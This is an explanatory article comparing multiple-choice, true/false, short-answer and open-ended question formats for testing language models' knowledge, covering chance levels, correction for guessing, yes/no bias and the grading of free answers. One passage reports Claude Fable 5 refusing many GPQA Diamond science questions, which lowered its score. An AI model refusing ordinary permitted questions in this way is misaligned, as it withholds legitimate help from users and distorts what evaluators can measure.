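# Multiple-choice questions compared with true/false, short-answer and open-ended formats for testing what language models know

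## What a knowledge test asks and the four question formats

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it is given. In a knowledge test, the model answers questions without access to anything it could look the answers up in, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. Researchers usually publish the questions as a benchmark, a fixed set that many models answer under the same rules, so that others can compare the scores.

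A tester has to infer what a model knows from its answers, and the reliability of that inference depends a good deal on the question format. To find out whether a model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a tester can state the fact and ask whether it is true (true/false), offer Canberra in a list of cities (multiple choice), ask for the name of the capital (short answer), or ask for an explanation in the model's own words (open-ended). Most test designers use multiple choice. The usual argument for it is that the correct answer is harder to guess than in a true/false question, and that responses are easier to grade than free answers.

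### One fact in four formats

An *item* is one test question, including any answer options. The table below shows the fact about Canberra as an item in each format. The last column gives the *chance level*, the average score from blind guessing.

| Format | Item | Correct answer | Marking | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | Canberra is the capital of Australia. True or false? | True | Compare one word with the key | 50% |
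| Multiple choice | Which city is the capital of Australia? A. Sydney B. Melbourne C. Canberra D. Perth | C | Compare one letter with the key | 25% |
| Short-answer | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Compare the reply with a reference answer | Close to 0 |
| Open-ended | Which city is the capital of Australia, and why is it neither Sydney nor Melbourne? | Names Canberra and explains the compromise between the two rival cities | Read the whole answer and judge it | Close to 0 |

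True/false items are the easiest to mark. *BHASA* (2023), a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, tells the model to answer only with True or False and reports accuracy. It also includes another binary format, the *two-option question*, in which the model chooses which of two names, such as Fred or Steve, fills the blank in a sentence. For the Australian example, the options would be Canberra and Sydney.

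A model that answers "True" to every true/false statement gets the Canberra item right whether or not it knows the answer. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) addresses this by asking twice. To score, the model must both accept Paris as the capital of France and reject Berlin.

In the multiple-choice version, Canberra is the *key*, the option that counts as correct, and the other three cities are *distractors*. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) describes distractors as plausible-sounding wrong options meant to test misunderstandings. Sydney is a good distractor because it is the largest city and many people mistake it for the capital, while Perth probably misleads fewer people.

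A program can mark a multiple-choice question without the model writing an answer. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which tests everyday knowledge in six languages, computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four options as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice.

A multiple-choice question without its options becomes a short-answer question, which educators call constructed response. "What is the capital of Australia?" can be answered without options, but a question that begins "Which of these best describes" cannot, as Balepur and colleagues point out. Short answers are also harder to mark. A program that looks for an exact match accepts "Canberra" but rejects "It's Canberra, in the ACT". The tester can write rules that reduce replies to a standard form, or use answer matching, where a second model checks whether the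 reply means the same as the reference answer.

Open-ended answers must be graded by a person or a *model judge*, a language model that marks without a reference answer. The grader must also know what earns credit, since a reply might name Canberra and then make up the history. Testers often write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, which can take a lot of work. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, has more than 48,000 rubric criteria written by experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports HealthBench results graded by an earlier Claude model.

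### Recognising an answer and producing one

True/false and multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise a right answer, while short-answer and open-ended questions test whether it can produce one. Recognising an answer can take less knowledge. For example, a model that hasn't learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia may still choose it by eliminating Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, which it has learned are state capitals. It then gets the same mark as a model that had learned the answer itself.

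Balepur and colleagues call picking an answer validation and writing one generation, and they cite research in which language models were inconsistent between the two. Doing well at picking answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can write them well. A multiple-choice test is a fair sample of tasks that require validation, such as ranking search results or grading another model's work.

The gap between the two can be large. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on the same problems with four options to choose from and with no options, where the model had to write a small program to compute the answer. GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% with options and 53.0% without them, even when any answer within 20% of the true value counted as correct. Correcting for guessing lowers the first score only to 73.5%,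 so lucky guesses explain only a small part of the difference. However, a model can know the relevant science and still write a faulty program, so these results don't show how large the gap would be for plain facts like the one about Canberra.

The format of a question also affects what kind of knowledge it can test. Teachers often use Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks educational goals from recalling, understanding and applying up to analysing, evaluating and creating. Balepur and colleagues conclude from research on students that multiple-choice questions mainly cover the lower levels and are hard to write for the upper ones. This matters little for a test of facts, but it is a problem when a high score on facts is taken as evidence of expertise.

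### Chance level, reliability and validity

With *K* options, the chance level is 1/*K*. When a benchmark mixes items with different numbers of options, as many do, its chance level is the average of 1/*K* over the items. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) calculated a chance level of 28% for its exam questions. LLaMA 3, an open model from Meta, scored 31.01%, which is not significantly better than guessing, so the score doesn't show that the model knew nearly a third of the material. Mathstral, a small mathematics model, scored 21.94%, below the chance level.

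A test's average chance level can hide large differences between topics. *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,435 multiple-choice items about safety, with an overall chance level of 36.7%. The chance level is 49.5% for items on offensive language and 26.0% for those on illegal activities. A model that scores 50% on both topics has shown essentially no knowledge about offensive language but a fair amount about illegal activities.

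*Reliability* is how little a score would change if someone repeated the test, perhaps with the options in a new order, or marked it again, perhaps with a different grader. Scores for free answers can be sensitive to the choice of grader. Anthropic notes that on DRACO, a benchmark of long research reports graded against rubrics, this choice can move scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the systems stays the same.

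*Validity* is how far a score reflects the knowledge the test is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. If the correct option were the longest one in every item of a geography test, a model that always picked the longest option would get a perfect score on every run, even if it knew no geography.

A test score can also understate what a model knows. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% for Claude Fable 5 when a second Claude model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. The score was 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong. Although the lower score is a reasonable measure of what a user would get from Fable 5 alone, it doesn't measure the model's knowledge of science well.

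### From school examinations to language models

Multiple choice began as a way to save teachers' time. Balepur and colleagues trace it to 1914 and Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test. Kelly published an account of the test in 1916, presenting it as an efficient measure of reading comprehension. Its marking was also objective, meaning any two markers with the same key would give the same mark. In 1917 the psychologist Robert Yerkes used the format at scale in the Army Alpha and Beta tests, which assessed the intelligence of United States Army personnel.

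People at first scored multiple-choice tests by hand. Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson worked with IBM on machines to score them, and automatic scoring spread the format to schools, college admissions, language certificates and driving-permit exams. Some exams still use other formats, such as France's *baccalauréat*, which relies on long essays.

Language-processing researchers first borrowed questions from human exams and then wrote their own. An early landmark, MCTest (2013), contained 660 children's stories with four-option questions about them. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) explains that a fixed set of labels let MCTest's designers avoid the ambiguity of free-text answers. MCTest tested comprehension because it supplied the story. Later benchmarks had questions about science or everyday life with no passage, so they tested what the model had learned in training. The best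 known of these, MMLU (2020), covers 57 subjects.

Earlier systems usually scored each option separately. In 2023 Robinson and Wingate showed that the question and all the options could go into a single prompt, as on an exam paper, and this soon became standard. Companies began to advertise their models' scores, which gave researchers a reason to write more multiple-choice benchmarks.

### The reasons that benchmark authors give

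Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, give an unusually explicit account. They built BenchMaker, a system in which a language model writes new benchmarks to order, and they chose multiple choice for four reasons:

- Versatility: the format suits most capabilities that one might want to test.
- Accuracy: differences in how models lay out their answers do not lead to marking errors.
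- Efficiency: marking needs no outside component such as a model judge.
- Easy conversion: each item comes with a written rationale, so it can become a free-text item later.

The versatility claim is the weakest of these, since a question that supplies the answer cannot test whether a model can write one. The middle two reasons recur in other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues wanted automatic marking for SafetyBench because human marking is slow and expensive and the available safety classifiers make mistakes. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* adds that fixed options allow direct comparison across languages. *FarsEval-PKBETS* (2025), a Persian benchmark, also says that many benchmarks use only multiple-choice questions because they are easier to mark automatically. It recommends against relying on that format and includes short-answer and descriptive questions.

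Multiple-choice tests can be much faster to run than tests with written answers. *EQUATOR* (2025) cites an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which the model Qwen1.5-32B took 7 hours to write out its answers and 13 minutes to do a four-option version. The four-option version was about 32 times faster because the choice was read directly from the model's probabilities. Much of this advantage disappears if a model reasons at length before it picks a letter, because it has to generate all that text.

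These reasons all compare multiple choice with free answers, not with true/false questions, which are just as quick to mark. *RuozhiBench* (2025), which tests models on trick questions with faulty premises, gives nearly the same reasons for using two options, namely consistent choices, less computation and a clear criterion of success. Convenience alone is therefore not enough to choose between two options and four.

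Papers mostly raise the guessing argument indirectly. *FarsEval-PKBETS* mentions the 25% chance of a lucky guess as a drawback of multiple choice, but not that a binary item doubles it to 50%. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* comes closest to a direct comparison. It requires two correct true/false judgments to bring the difficulty near that of a multiple-choice item, which implies that one judgment would be too easy. Whatever their reasons, benchmark designers have mostly avoided binary items. In a review of existing benchmarks, *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found that multiple choice was the most common format and true/false or yes/no the least common.

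### How much of current testing is multiple choice

Balepur and colleagues counted the tasks in three prominent collections from 2023 and 2024. Multiple-choice tasks made up 32% of those in HELM, a broad evaluation suite from Stanford, 71% in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and 79% in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. By comparison, they estimated that only 7.2% of the queries people made in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something.

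Those shares are now out of date, at least for the leading developers. The summary table in Anthropic's system card of September 2026 consists mainly of long practical tasks, such as repairing software or operating a computer. Its main test of academic knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam, mixes multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and another Claude model grades the replies. The clearest multiple-choice tests left in the chapter on capabilities are both multilingual. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.0% on GMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, and 93.0% on MILU, which covers English and ten Indian languages. Its predecessor scored 93.6% and 92.9%, so both tests have little room left to separate new models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, opens with software migrations and a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

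Multiple choice is still in use, however. Vals AI still runs GPQA Diamond, and Vellum, a company that sells tools for AI developers, discusses GPQA among the academic results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Researchers also still write new multiple-choice benchmarks, including *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*. The format has declined more in the headline results of product announcements than in tests of factual knowledge.

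### The two claims behind the format

The first claim is that multiple choice is harder than a binary item. A blind guess does succeed less often, one time in four instead of one time in two, but few models guess blindly. If the distractors for the Canberra item were London, Tokyo and Cairo, the chance level would still be 25%, but almost any model could choose Canberra without knowing the capital of Australia. Whether four options are harder in practice depends on whether the extra distractors are plausible to a model that is unsure.

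The second claim is that multiple choice is more exact than a free answer, where "exact" can refer to the marking or to the measurement of what the model knows. A program can match the chosen letter to the correct one without error, but it gives full marks to a model that picked the right letter at random. A grader will sometimes misjudge a free answer, but a model that answers "Canberra" has produced the name without being shown a list of options.

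## Multiple choice or true/false: guessing, difficulty and precision

"Multiple choice is harder than true/false" can mean that it has a lower chance level, that each item takes more knowledge to answer, or that models score lower on it. An item can be harder in one of these senses and easier in another. The Canberra item with London, Tokyo and Cairo as distractors has half the chance level of the true/false statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia", but the statement is a better test of whether a model knows the capital.

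A tester can calculate the effect of the chance level before running the test. The other two depend on the wording of the items and on the models, so testers need experiments to measure them.

### The know-or-guess model

The simplest account of guessing assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks an option blindly. Suppose it knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. With two options per question, it guesses about 20 of the other 40 correctly and scores 80%. With four options it gets about 10 of them right and scores 70%, and with ten options it gets about 4 right and scores 64%. In general, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among *K* options has an expected score of

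*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*K*

Solving this for *k* gives the *chance-corrected accuracy*:

*k* = (*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

Blind guessing now scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. GPT-5.5's four-option score of 80.1% in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* becomes (0.801 − 0.25)/0.75, or 73.5%. Scores below chance become negative. Mathstral's 21.94% on an exam with a chance level of 28% becomes about −8%, which is best read as no sign of knowledge.

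Correction for guessing never changes the ranking of models that took the same test, because it rescales all their scores in the same way. It matters when comparing scores on sets of questions with different chance levels. On SafetyBench, a raw score of 50% becomes about 1% after correction for the items on offensive language and 32% for those on illegal activities.

### How many questions each format needs

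Lucky guesses also make a score less precise. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. For a raw score *p* on *n* independent items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *K* options, the correction for guessing divides the score by 1 − 1/*K*, which doubles the standard error for two options and increases it by a third for four.

The table shows the results for a model that knows 60% of the answers on a 500-item test. The last column gives the number of items needed to match the precision of 500 four-option items.

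| Options | Expected raw score | Standard error of raw score | Standard error of estimated *k* | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.8 points | 3.6 points | 857 |
| 4 | 70% | 2.0 points | 2.7 points | 500 |
| 10 | 64% | 2.1 points | 2.4 points | 381 |
| None, no lucky guesses | 60% | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | 321 |

A tester needs about 1.7 times as many two-option items as four-option items to measure knowledge with equal precision, even though the raw two-option score has the smallest error. With two options, the whole range of knowledge falls between scores of 50% and 100%, so a 10-point difference in knowledge changes the raw score by only 5 points, compared with 7.5 points with four options.

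That ratio depends on how much the model knows. Substituting the first formula into the standard error gives a variance for the estimated *k* of

(1 − *k*)(*k* + 1/(*K* − 1)) / *n*

The ratio of two-option to four-option items needed is then (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 1/3). It is 3 for a model that knows almost nothing, 1.7 for one that knows 60%, and close to 1.5 for one that knows nearly everything, so true/false is least efficient on very hard tests, where most models know little. Going from four options to ten reduces the number of items needed by about another quarter, if the writer can find nine good distractors for each item.

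### Guesses that aren't blind

The know-or-guess model leaves out partial knowledge. Suppose the model in the table can always rule out two of the three distractors when it doesn't know the answer. It then guesses between two options and scores 80% on a four-option test. The four-option formula gives 73%, although the model knows only 60% of the answers.

Students seem to guess in this informed way most of the time. Brassil and Couch (2019), in *Multiple-true-false questions reveal more thoroughly the complexity of student thinking*, fitted several statistical models to biology students' exam answers. The best model assumed that unsure students weighed the options by how attractive each looked. Replacing this assumption with blind guessing made the fit much worse, and adding a separate group of blind guessers did not improve it enough to justify the extra complexity. They also cite a review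 of 80 years of studies, in which students chose the fourth and fifth most popular options less than 5% of the time. An option that nobody picks does not lower the chance that a guess is correct.

Language models can use the answer options to make an informed guess. In the environmental-science experiment, models often calculated a wrong value and then chose the nearest option. Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built *CulturalBench*, a set of questions about customs in 45 countries and regions, and tried a simple rule on the four-option version. The rule ignores the question and picks the option whose text is closest in meaning to the name of the country, as measured by a separate language-processing model. It scored 40.4%, which would count as knowing 21% of the answers after the standard correction.

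Chance-corrected accuracy on a multiple-choice test is therefore usually an upper estimate of the share of answers a model knows. It can be an underestimate if the test has many tempting wrong answers. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will choose Sydney rather than guess, and enough errors of this kind can take its score below the chance level.

### The case for true/false

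A true/false item gives less information than a four-option item, but it may also take less work to write. In the example above, true/false is more efficient if an item takes less than 58% of the work of a four-option one, which is realistic. A four-option question about the capital of Australia needs three wrong cities that might tempt someone who is unsure, while a true statement needs none and a false statement needs only one.

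Jenkins (2025), in *Do True-False Question Variants Create Bias?*, summarises a review of 17 textbooks on educational testing from 1980 to 1991. According to the textbooks, true/false questions cover a lot of content, are easy to write and quick to mark, and require little reading. The main drawbacks they list are guessing and superficial or badly worded questions. They also note that a student can reject a false statement without knowing the right answer. A model can, for instance, mark "Perth is the capital of Australia" as false without knowing that the capital is Canberra.

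Reading time matters less for a language model than for a student in a timed exam, so true/false questions save benchmark designers work mostly in writing and checking the items. These savings can be smaller than they look. For *MSQA*, Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn longer questions and answers into 1,757 true/false questions about materials science. The first attempts often included details that gave the answer away, leaned heavily towards true statements, and lacked the approximations and thresholds that would have made them difficult. The researchers had to set the answer to each item in advance and rewrite their instructions.

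Research on classroom tests supports the arithmetic on guessing. Jenkins cites statistical work by Burton and Miller showing that blind guessing lowers the reliability of true/false tests and that adding questions restores some of it. Jenkins also cites a study of an undergraduate engineering course in which students' scores on true/false and open-ended questions correlated well. A true/false test with enough questions can evidently measure something useful, even though a single question provides little information.

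### Multiple-true-false items

A *multiple-true-false item* has the same question and options as a multiple-choice item, but the model marks each option true or false separately. With four options, a blind guesser gets all four right one time in 16, or 6.25%. If a tester gives credit only when every answer is right, blind guessing succeeds about as often as it does on a multiple-choice question with 16 options.

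Brassil and Couch could compare this format with ordinary multiple choice on identically worded questions. Their 36 questions, each with one true option and three false ones, came from four exams in an introductory biology course. Each of the 194 students answered half the questions in each format. An earlier analysis of the same data estimated that nearly half of the students who answered a multiple-choice question correctly would also have accepted at least one distractor if given the chance.

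In the new analysis, the share of students who answered a multiple-choice question correctly was well above the estimated share who understood all its options, and the gap varied from question to question. The share who judged all four options correctly in the multiple-true-false format was close to that estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate came from the same exam answers rather than an independent check such as an interview. There is firmer evidence that multiple-true-false answers predicted how often students would choose each multiple-choice option, while multiple-choice answers were poor predictors of multiple-true-false answers.

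Brassil and Couch cite classroom studies from 1982 and 1989, along with their own group's work, in which multiple-true-false tests were more reliable than multiple-choice tests, even after allowing for the number of items and the testing time. Reliability was measured by coefficient alpha, which reflects how consistently a test's items separate strong students from weak ones. However, a student's answers about the options of a single question may be right or wrong together, which can raise alpha without improving the test.

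Multiple-true-false items demand more knowledge only if the options are independent. Anyone who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital, and that the country has only one, can reject Sydney, Melbourne and Perth without knowing anything more. A question such as "Which of these are federal territories of Australia?" requires a separate decision about each option.

Chiu and colleagues turned the 1,696 four-option questions in CulturalBench into 6,784 true/false judgments, and gave credit for a question only when a model judged all four options correctly. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, scored 89.6% on the multiple-choice version and 61.4% on the true/false version. Correcting for guessing lowers these scores to 86% and 59%, so guessing explains almost none of the drop.

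The researchers take the drop as evidence that models can guess their way through the multiple-choice version, but the scoring rule could account for much of it. A model that judges 88.5% of single statements correctly, with its mistakes spread at random, would get all four right in about 61% of questions. This matches o1's score, and 88.5% is only slightly below o1's multiple-choice accuracy.

The 142 questions with more than one correct answer provide better evidence of missing knowledge. For example, chopsticks and spoons are both correct answers to the question of which utensils Chinese people usually use. Models averaged 20.9% on these questions and 49.6% on those with a single correct answer, while people's scores differed by only 6.1 points between the two types.

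Designers can also combine true/false statements into multiple-choice items. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) does this with questions from Swiss law exams. Each item presents two to five statements, and its options are different combinations of them, such as "only statements i and iii are correct". This keeps the original statements but lowers the chance level from 50% to between 25% and about 3%, because the items have 4 to 32 options.

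### Yes/no bias

The know-or-guess model also assumes that a language model is equally likely to answer "true" or "false" when guessing. In practice, many language models favour one answer, a tendency called *yes/no bias*.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models the same questions about legal texts in several wordings. The neutral version offered two descriptions, for example whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void". Another version asked whether the clause was valid, so "no" replaced the second description. In English, all five models answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second description. GPT-4o chose the second description 37% of the time and "no" 63% of the time. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

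Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, because they also seemed to overuse it when asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The counts for that wording don't support the conclusion. "No" there means that the clause is valid, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times models chose the second description, "Void". The matching comparison is with the first description, and all five models answered "no" less often than they chose that description. GPT-4o chose it 2,129 times but answered "no" 1,476 times. The English results fit a tendency to reject whatever description the question puts forward. Either tendency would produce too many "false" answers on a test of plain true/false statements.

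Other studies also found a lean towards "no". *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean on yes/no questions in every model it tested, and a more even spread of answers on four-option questions. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight recent models in six languages to judge the behaviour of people in short stories. They asked, for example, both whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. When asked plain questions, all eight models leaned towards "no" in all six languages. On average, models were 22 percentage points less likely to give a verdict, such as "wrong", when the question named that verdict than when it named the opposite.

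These were moral judgments, with no correct answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to factual questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds that a model's "yes" reflects its verdict, its preference for a particular word and its preference for the option printed first. Across ten leading models, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer, and the pattern differed between models.

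Some models lean towards "yes" and others towards "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short inferences with words like "probably" and "must". A typical item says that someone is probably going to be at a party and asks whether they might be there. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". The smallest Qwen3 model was right on about 94% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and about 10% of those whose answer was "no". For IBM's Granite 3.2, the figures were 29% and 89%. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so models that reason before answering may be less biased.

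Students usually lean towards answering "true". Jenkins wrote 33 questions in both a true and a false version and gave them to 53 engineering students, who averaged 82% on the true versions and 59% on the false ones. A test designer can't assume that models share this bias, or that one model's bias applies to another.

### Balanced keys and separate accuracies

A tester can keep yes/no bias from distorting the score by making half of the statements true and half false. Suppose that a model says "false" with probability *g* whenever it doesn't know the answer. Its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *g*) on true statements and *k* + (1 − *k*)*g* on false ones. These add up to 1 + *k*, so

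*k* = (accuracy on true statements) + (accuracy on false statements) − 1

The bias *g* cancels out. A model that knows 60% of the answers and says "false" 90% of the time when unsure would score 64% on true statements and 96% on false ones. Its total on a balanced test would be 80%, the same as for an unbiased model with equal knowledge. If 70% of the statements were false, its total would rise to 86%, and the usual correction for guessing would put its knowledge at 73%.

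The total score on a balanced test doesn't show whether a model is biased, so testers should report the two accuracies separately. The small Qwen3 model in the study by Hasan and colleagues had an overall accuracy of 54.8%, which might look slightly better than guessing. Its separate accuracies of 94% and 10% give a *k* of about 3%, and the model answered "yes" to nearly everything.

Hasan and colleagues call the lower of the two accuracies the competence floor. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 50% for one that tosses a coin. Only 9 of the 29 models were above 50%. The floor is good at exposing bias but doesn't separate it from lack of knowledge. Granite's floor of 29% looks worse than coin-tossing, but its two accuracies add up to 117%, which suggests that it could answer about 17% of the questions without guessing. A test of knowledge should therefore report the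 sum as well as the floor.

A balanced key is easy to arrange. MSQA, for example, has 878 true items and 879 false ones. One textbook that Jenkins discusses warns against an exact balance, because students who know about it could use it to improve their guesses. This isn't a concern when a model gets each item in a separate conversation and can't count its earlier answers.

Negative wording is also worth avoiding. In Hasan and colleagues' study, models averaged 68% on questions that began "Does it follow that" and 29% on those that began "Does it not follow that". A "yes" to the second form is ambiguous even when people are talking to each other, so part of the difference comes from the wording rather than from faulty reasoning.

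Two-option questions also avoid yes/no bias. TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, has moved to this format. Random guessing still scores 50% on average, and a model can favor the first or second option instead of "yes" or "no".

### Do models find multiple choice harder?

The lower chance level should make multiple-choice scores lower, if everything else is equal. The available comparisons show that it seldom is.

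Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on practice questions for a certificate in Scrum, a method of organising software projects. Multiple-choice questions with a single answer were easier for the models, which averaged 94.45% on them and 87.5% on true/false questions. If the multiple-choice questions had four options each, correcting for guessing lowers these scores to about 93% and 75%, which widens the gap.

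However, the comparison used only 32 questions of each kind, so the standard error of the gap could be as large as 7 points, about the size of the gap itself. The researchers ran the same questions several times, but that can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

Some of the true/false mistakes also reflect the wording of the items more than the models' knowledge. All three models accepted the statement that the Product Backlog, Scrum's list of planned work, "might commit to a Product Goal". The answer key marks it false because the official guide makes the commitment compulsory. Vilar and colleagues attribute the mistake to the models giving too little weight to "might". But something that must happen also might happen, so "true" is a reasonable answer.

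A second statement called the Product Owner the "main" person responsible for engaging stakeholders, and again every model marked it true. The guide gives that responsibility to the whole team, so this error is more clearly due to the models. The correct answer to both items depends on a single word. Loose wording matters less in a multiple-choice question, because the correct option only has to be better than the others.

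Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026), in *EduArt*, found no clear difference in accuracy between multiple choice and true/false. They gave 12 models 871 art-history questions, including 370 single-answer multiple-choice questions and 83 sets of true/false statements. After adjusting for question language, the presence of an image and the model, the odds of a correct answer on true/false were 0.94 times those on multiple choice. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 1.15, so the data are compatible with a modest difference in either direction. Since true/false has the higher chance level, similar raw scores would imply that the models knew somewhat less of the material covered by the true/false statements.

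The same study measured how well each item separates strong models from weak ones by correlating models' results on the item with their total scores. The average correlation was 0.608 for multiple choice and 0.245 for true/false. Spinaci and colleagues attribute this difference to their scoring, which gives partial credit for each correct statement in a set. Lucky guesses would also weaken the correlation. The multiple-choice figure is slightly inflated because those questions make up over 40% of the test and so contribute heavily to the total score.

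Neither study tests the same facts in both formats, so if one set of questions is easier, that could hide or exaggerate the effect of the format. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* comes closer to a direct comparison. It presents each of 300 school mathematics problems with five options, with a correct answer to confirm, and with a wrong answer to reject. The table gives the published accuracies and, in the last two columns, the share of problems known, as estimated with the formulas above.

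| Model | Five options | Correct answer offered ("true") | Wrong answer offered ("false") | *k* from five options | *k* from true/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 93.0% | 97.3% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.7% | 75.7% | 96.7% | 62% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 58% | 60% |
| Gemma 7B | 54.3% | 98.3% | 10.0% | 43% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.7% | 47.7% | 37.0% | −10% | −15% |

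For the three strongest models, the average true/false score is 6 to 17 points higher than the five-option score. After correction, the difference shrinks to between 2 and 10 points. Gemma averages 54% in both formats, but it reached its true/false score by accepting almost every answer. It often gave its verdict before doing any calculation. When it was instructed to solve the problem first, the gap between its two true/false accuracies fell from 88 points to 13.

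The wording of the answer options also made a difference. GPT-3.5 marked 76% of the right answers as correct when the options were "True" and "False", but only 49% when they were "Yes" and "No". Instructing it to solve the problem first removed the difference.

These are old models and the problems test arithmetic more than knowledge, but the design shows one reason the formats differed in difficulty, which the Scrum and EduArt comparisons can't show. The wrong answers in the true/false version were random numbers with the right number of digits, which a model can often reject after a rough estimate. Most of the five-option items had one wrong option within 5% of the correct value and another within 20%. The multiple-choice version was harder for the stronger models partly because its wrong answers were more plausible, and a test designer could have used the same close wrong answers in the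 true/false version.

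## Multiple choice or free answers: how exactly each can be graded

Free answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice answers because a good one can differ from the reference answer. A model asked who founded the Maratha Empire may write "Chhatrapati Shivaji Maharaj" or "Shivaji Raje Bhosle". *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of knowledge about India, accepts both names for the same king. Other answers are partly right, like one that names two of a book's three authors, or too vague, like "December" for an event on 20 December. A grader who follows the reference will also mark correct answers wrong when the reference is out of date or leaves out a valid alternative.

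These problems are smaller for short-answer questions, where the tester can usually write down what a correct reply must contain. Open-ended questions often have many good answers that share few words, so they need different grading methods.

### Matching the text of short answers

The grading method that takes the least work is to look for an exact match with a reference answer. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) checked this method against human judgments of 141 replies to factual questions. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong replies, but it rejected 48 of the 115 right ones (42%). Some of the rejected replies were paraphrases, and others failed because the reference list was incomplete or partly wrong.

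A looser rule accepts any reply that contains the reference. This reduced the number of right replies rejected from 48 to 19, but it also accepted 2 of the 26 wrong ones. On the Canberra question, it would accept "Many people say Canberra, but it's Sydney" because the reply contains the right name. The looser rule also still rejects synonyms, so if the reference were "Chhatrapati Shivaji Maharaj", it would reject "Shivaji Raje Bhosle".

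Some testers try to make matching easier by telling the model how to format its reply. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested an instruction to write "Final answer:" followed by the answer and nothing else. The instruction made little difference on multiple-choice tasks, but scores fell by 11.8% on DROP, a reading test, and by 30.5% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. A likely reason is that the models could not write out their working first.

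Mathematics is the main exception. A program can apply the rules of algebra to recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same answer, so it can mark most numerical replies almost perfectly without a human or a language model.

### Human graders

People recognise paraphrases easily, but they need rules for borderline cases. Under the guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), graders reject "December" when the reference is "December 20", and accept "December 20, in Paris" unless the added detail is wrong. Another tester could reasonably give "December" half a mark, which would change the model's score.

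Even with rules, graders disagree on a fair number of short answers. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people graded answers using the question, the reference answer and a rubric. When both gave a definite verdict, they agreed 92.7% of the time, about as often as each agreed with the automatic grader. Feng and colleagues' graders looked up the facts themselves instead of using a reference answer, and disagreed on 44 of 400 answers.

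Answers to specialist questions are harder still to grade. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) asked two people to compare 30 answers to GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, with the references. They reached the same definite verdict on 11 answers and opposite verdicts on one. On the other 18, at least one of them couldn't decide. They agreed on 26 of 30 answers to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A reference answer evidently doesn't help much if the grader doesn't know enough science to tell whether two technical phrases mean the same thing.

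### Model judges without a reference

A model judge has no reference answer, so it makes some of the same mistakes as the models it marks. A judge that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will accept "Sydney" and reject "Canberra".

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much a reference answer helps a judge on 500 pairs of answers. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Random guessing scores 0.5. Part of the last gain is mechanical, because a correct answer in this experiment repeats the reference. Correct answers to many plain factual questions do too, so the gain is still relevant to them.

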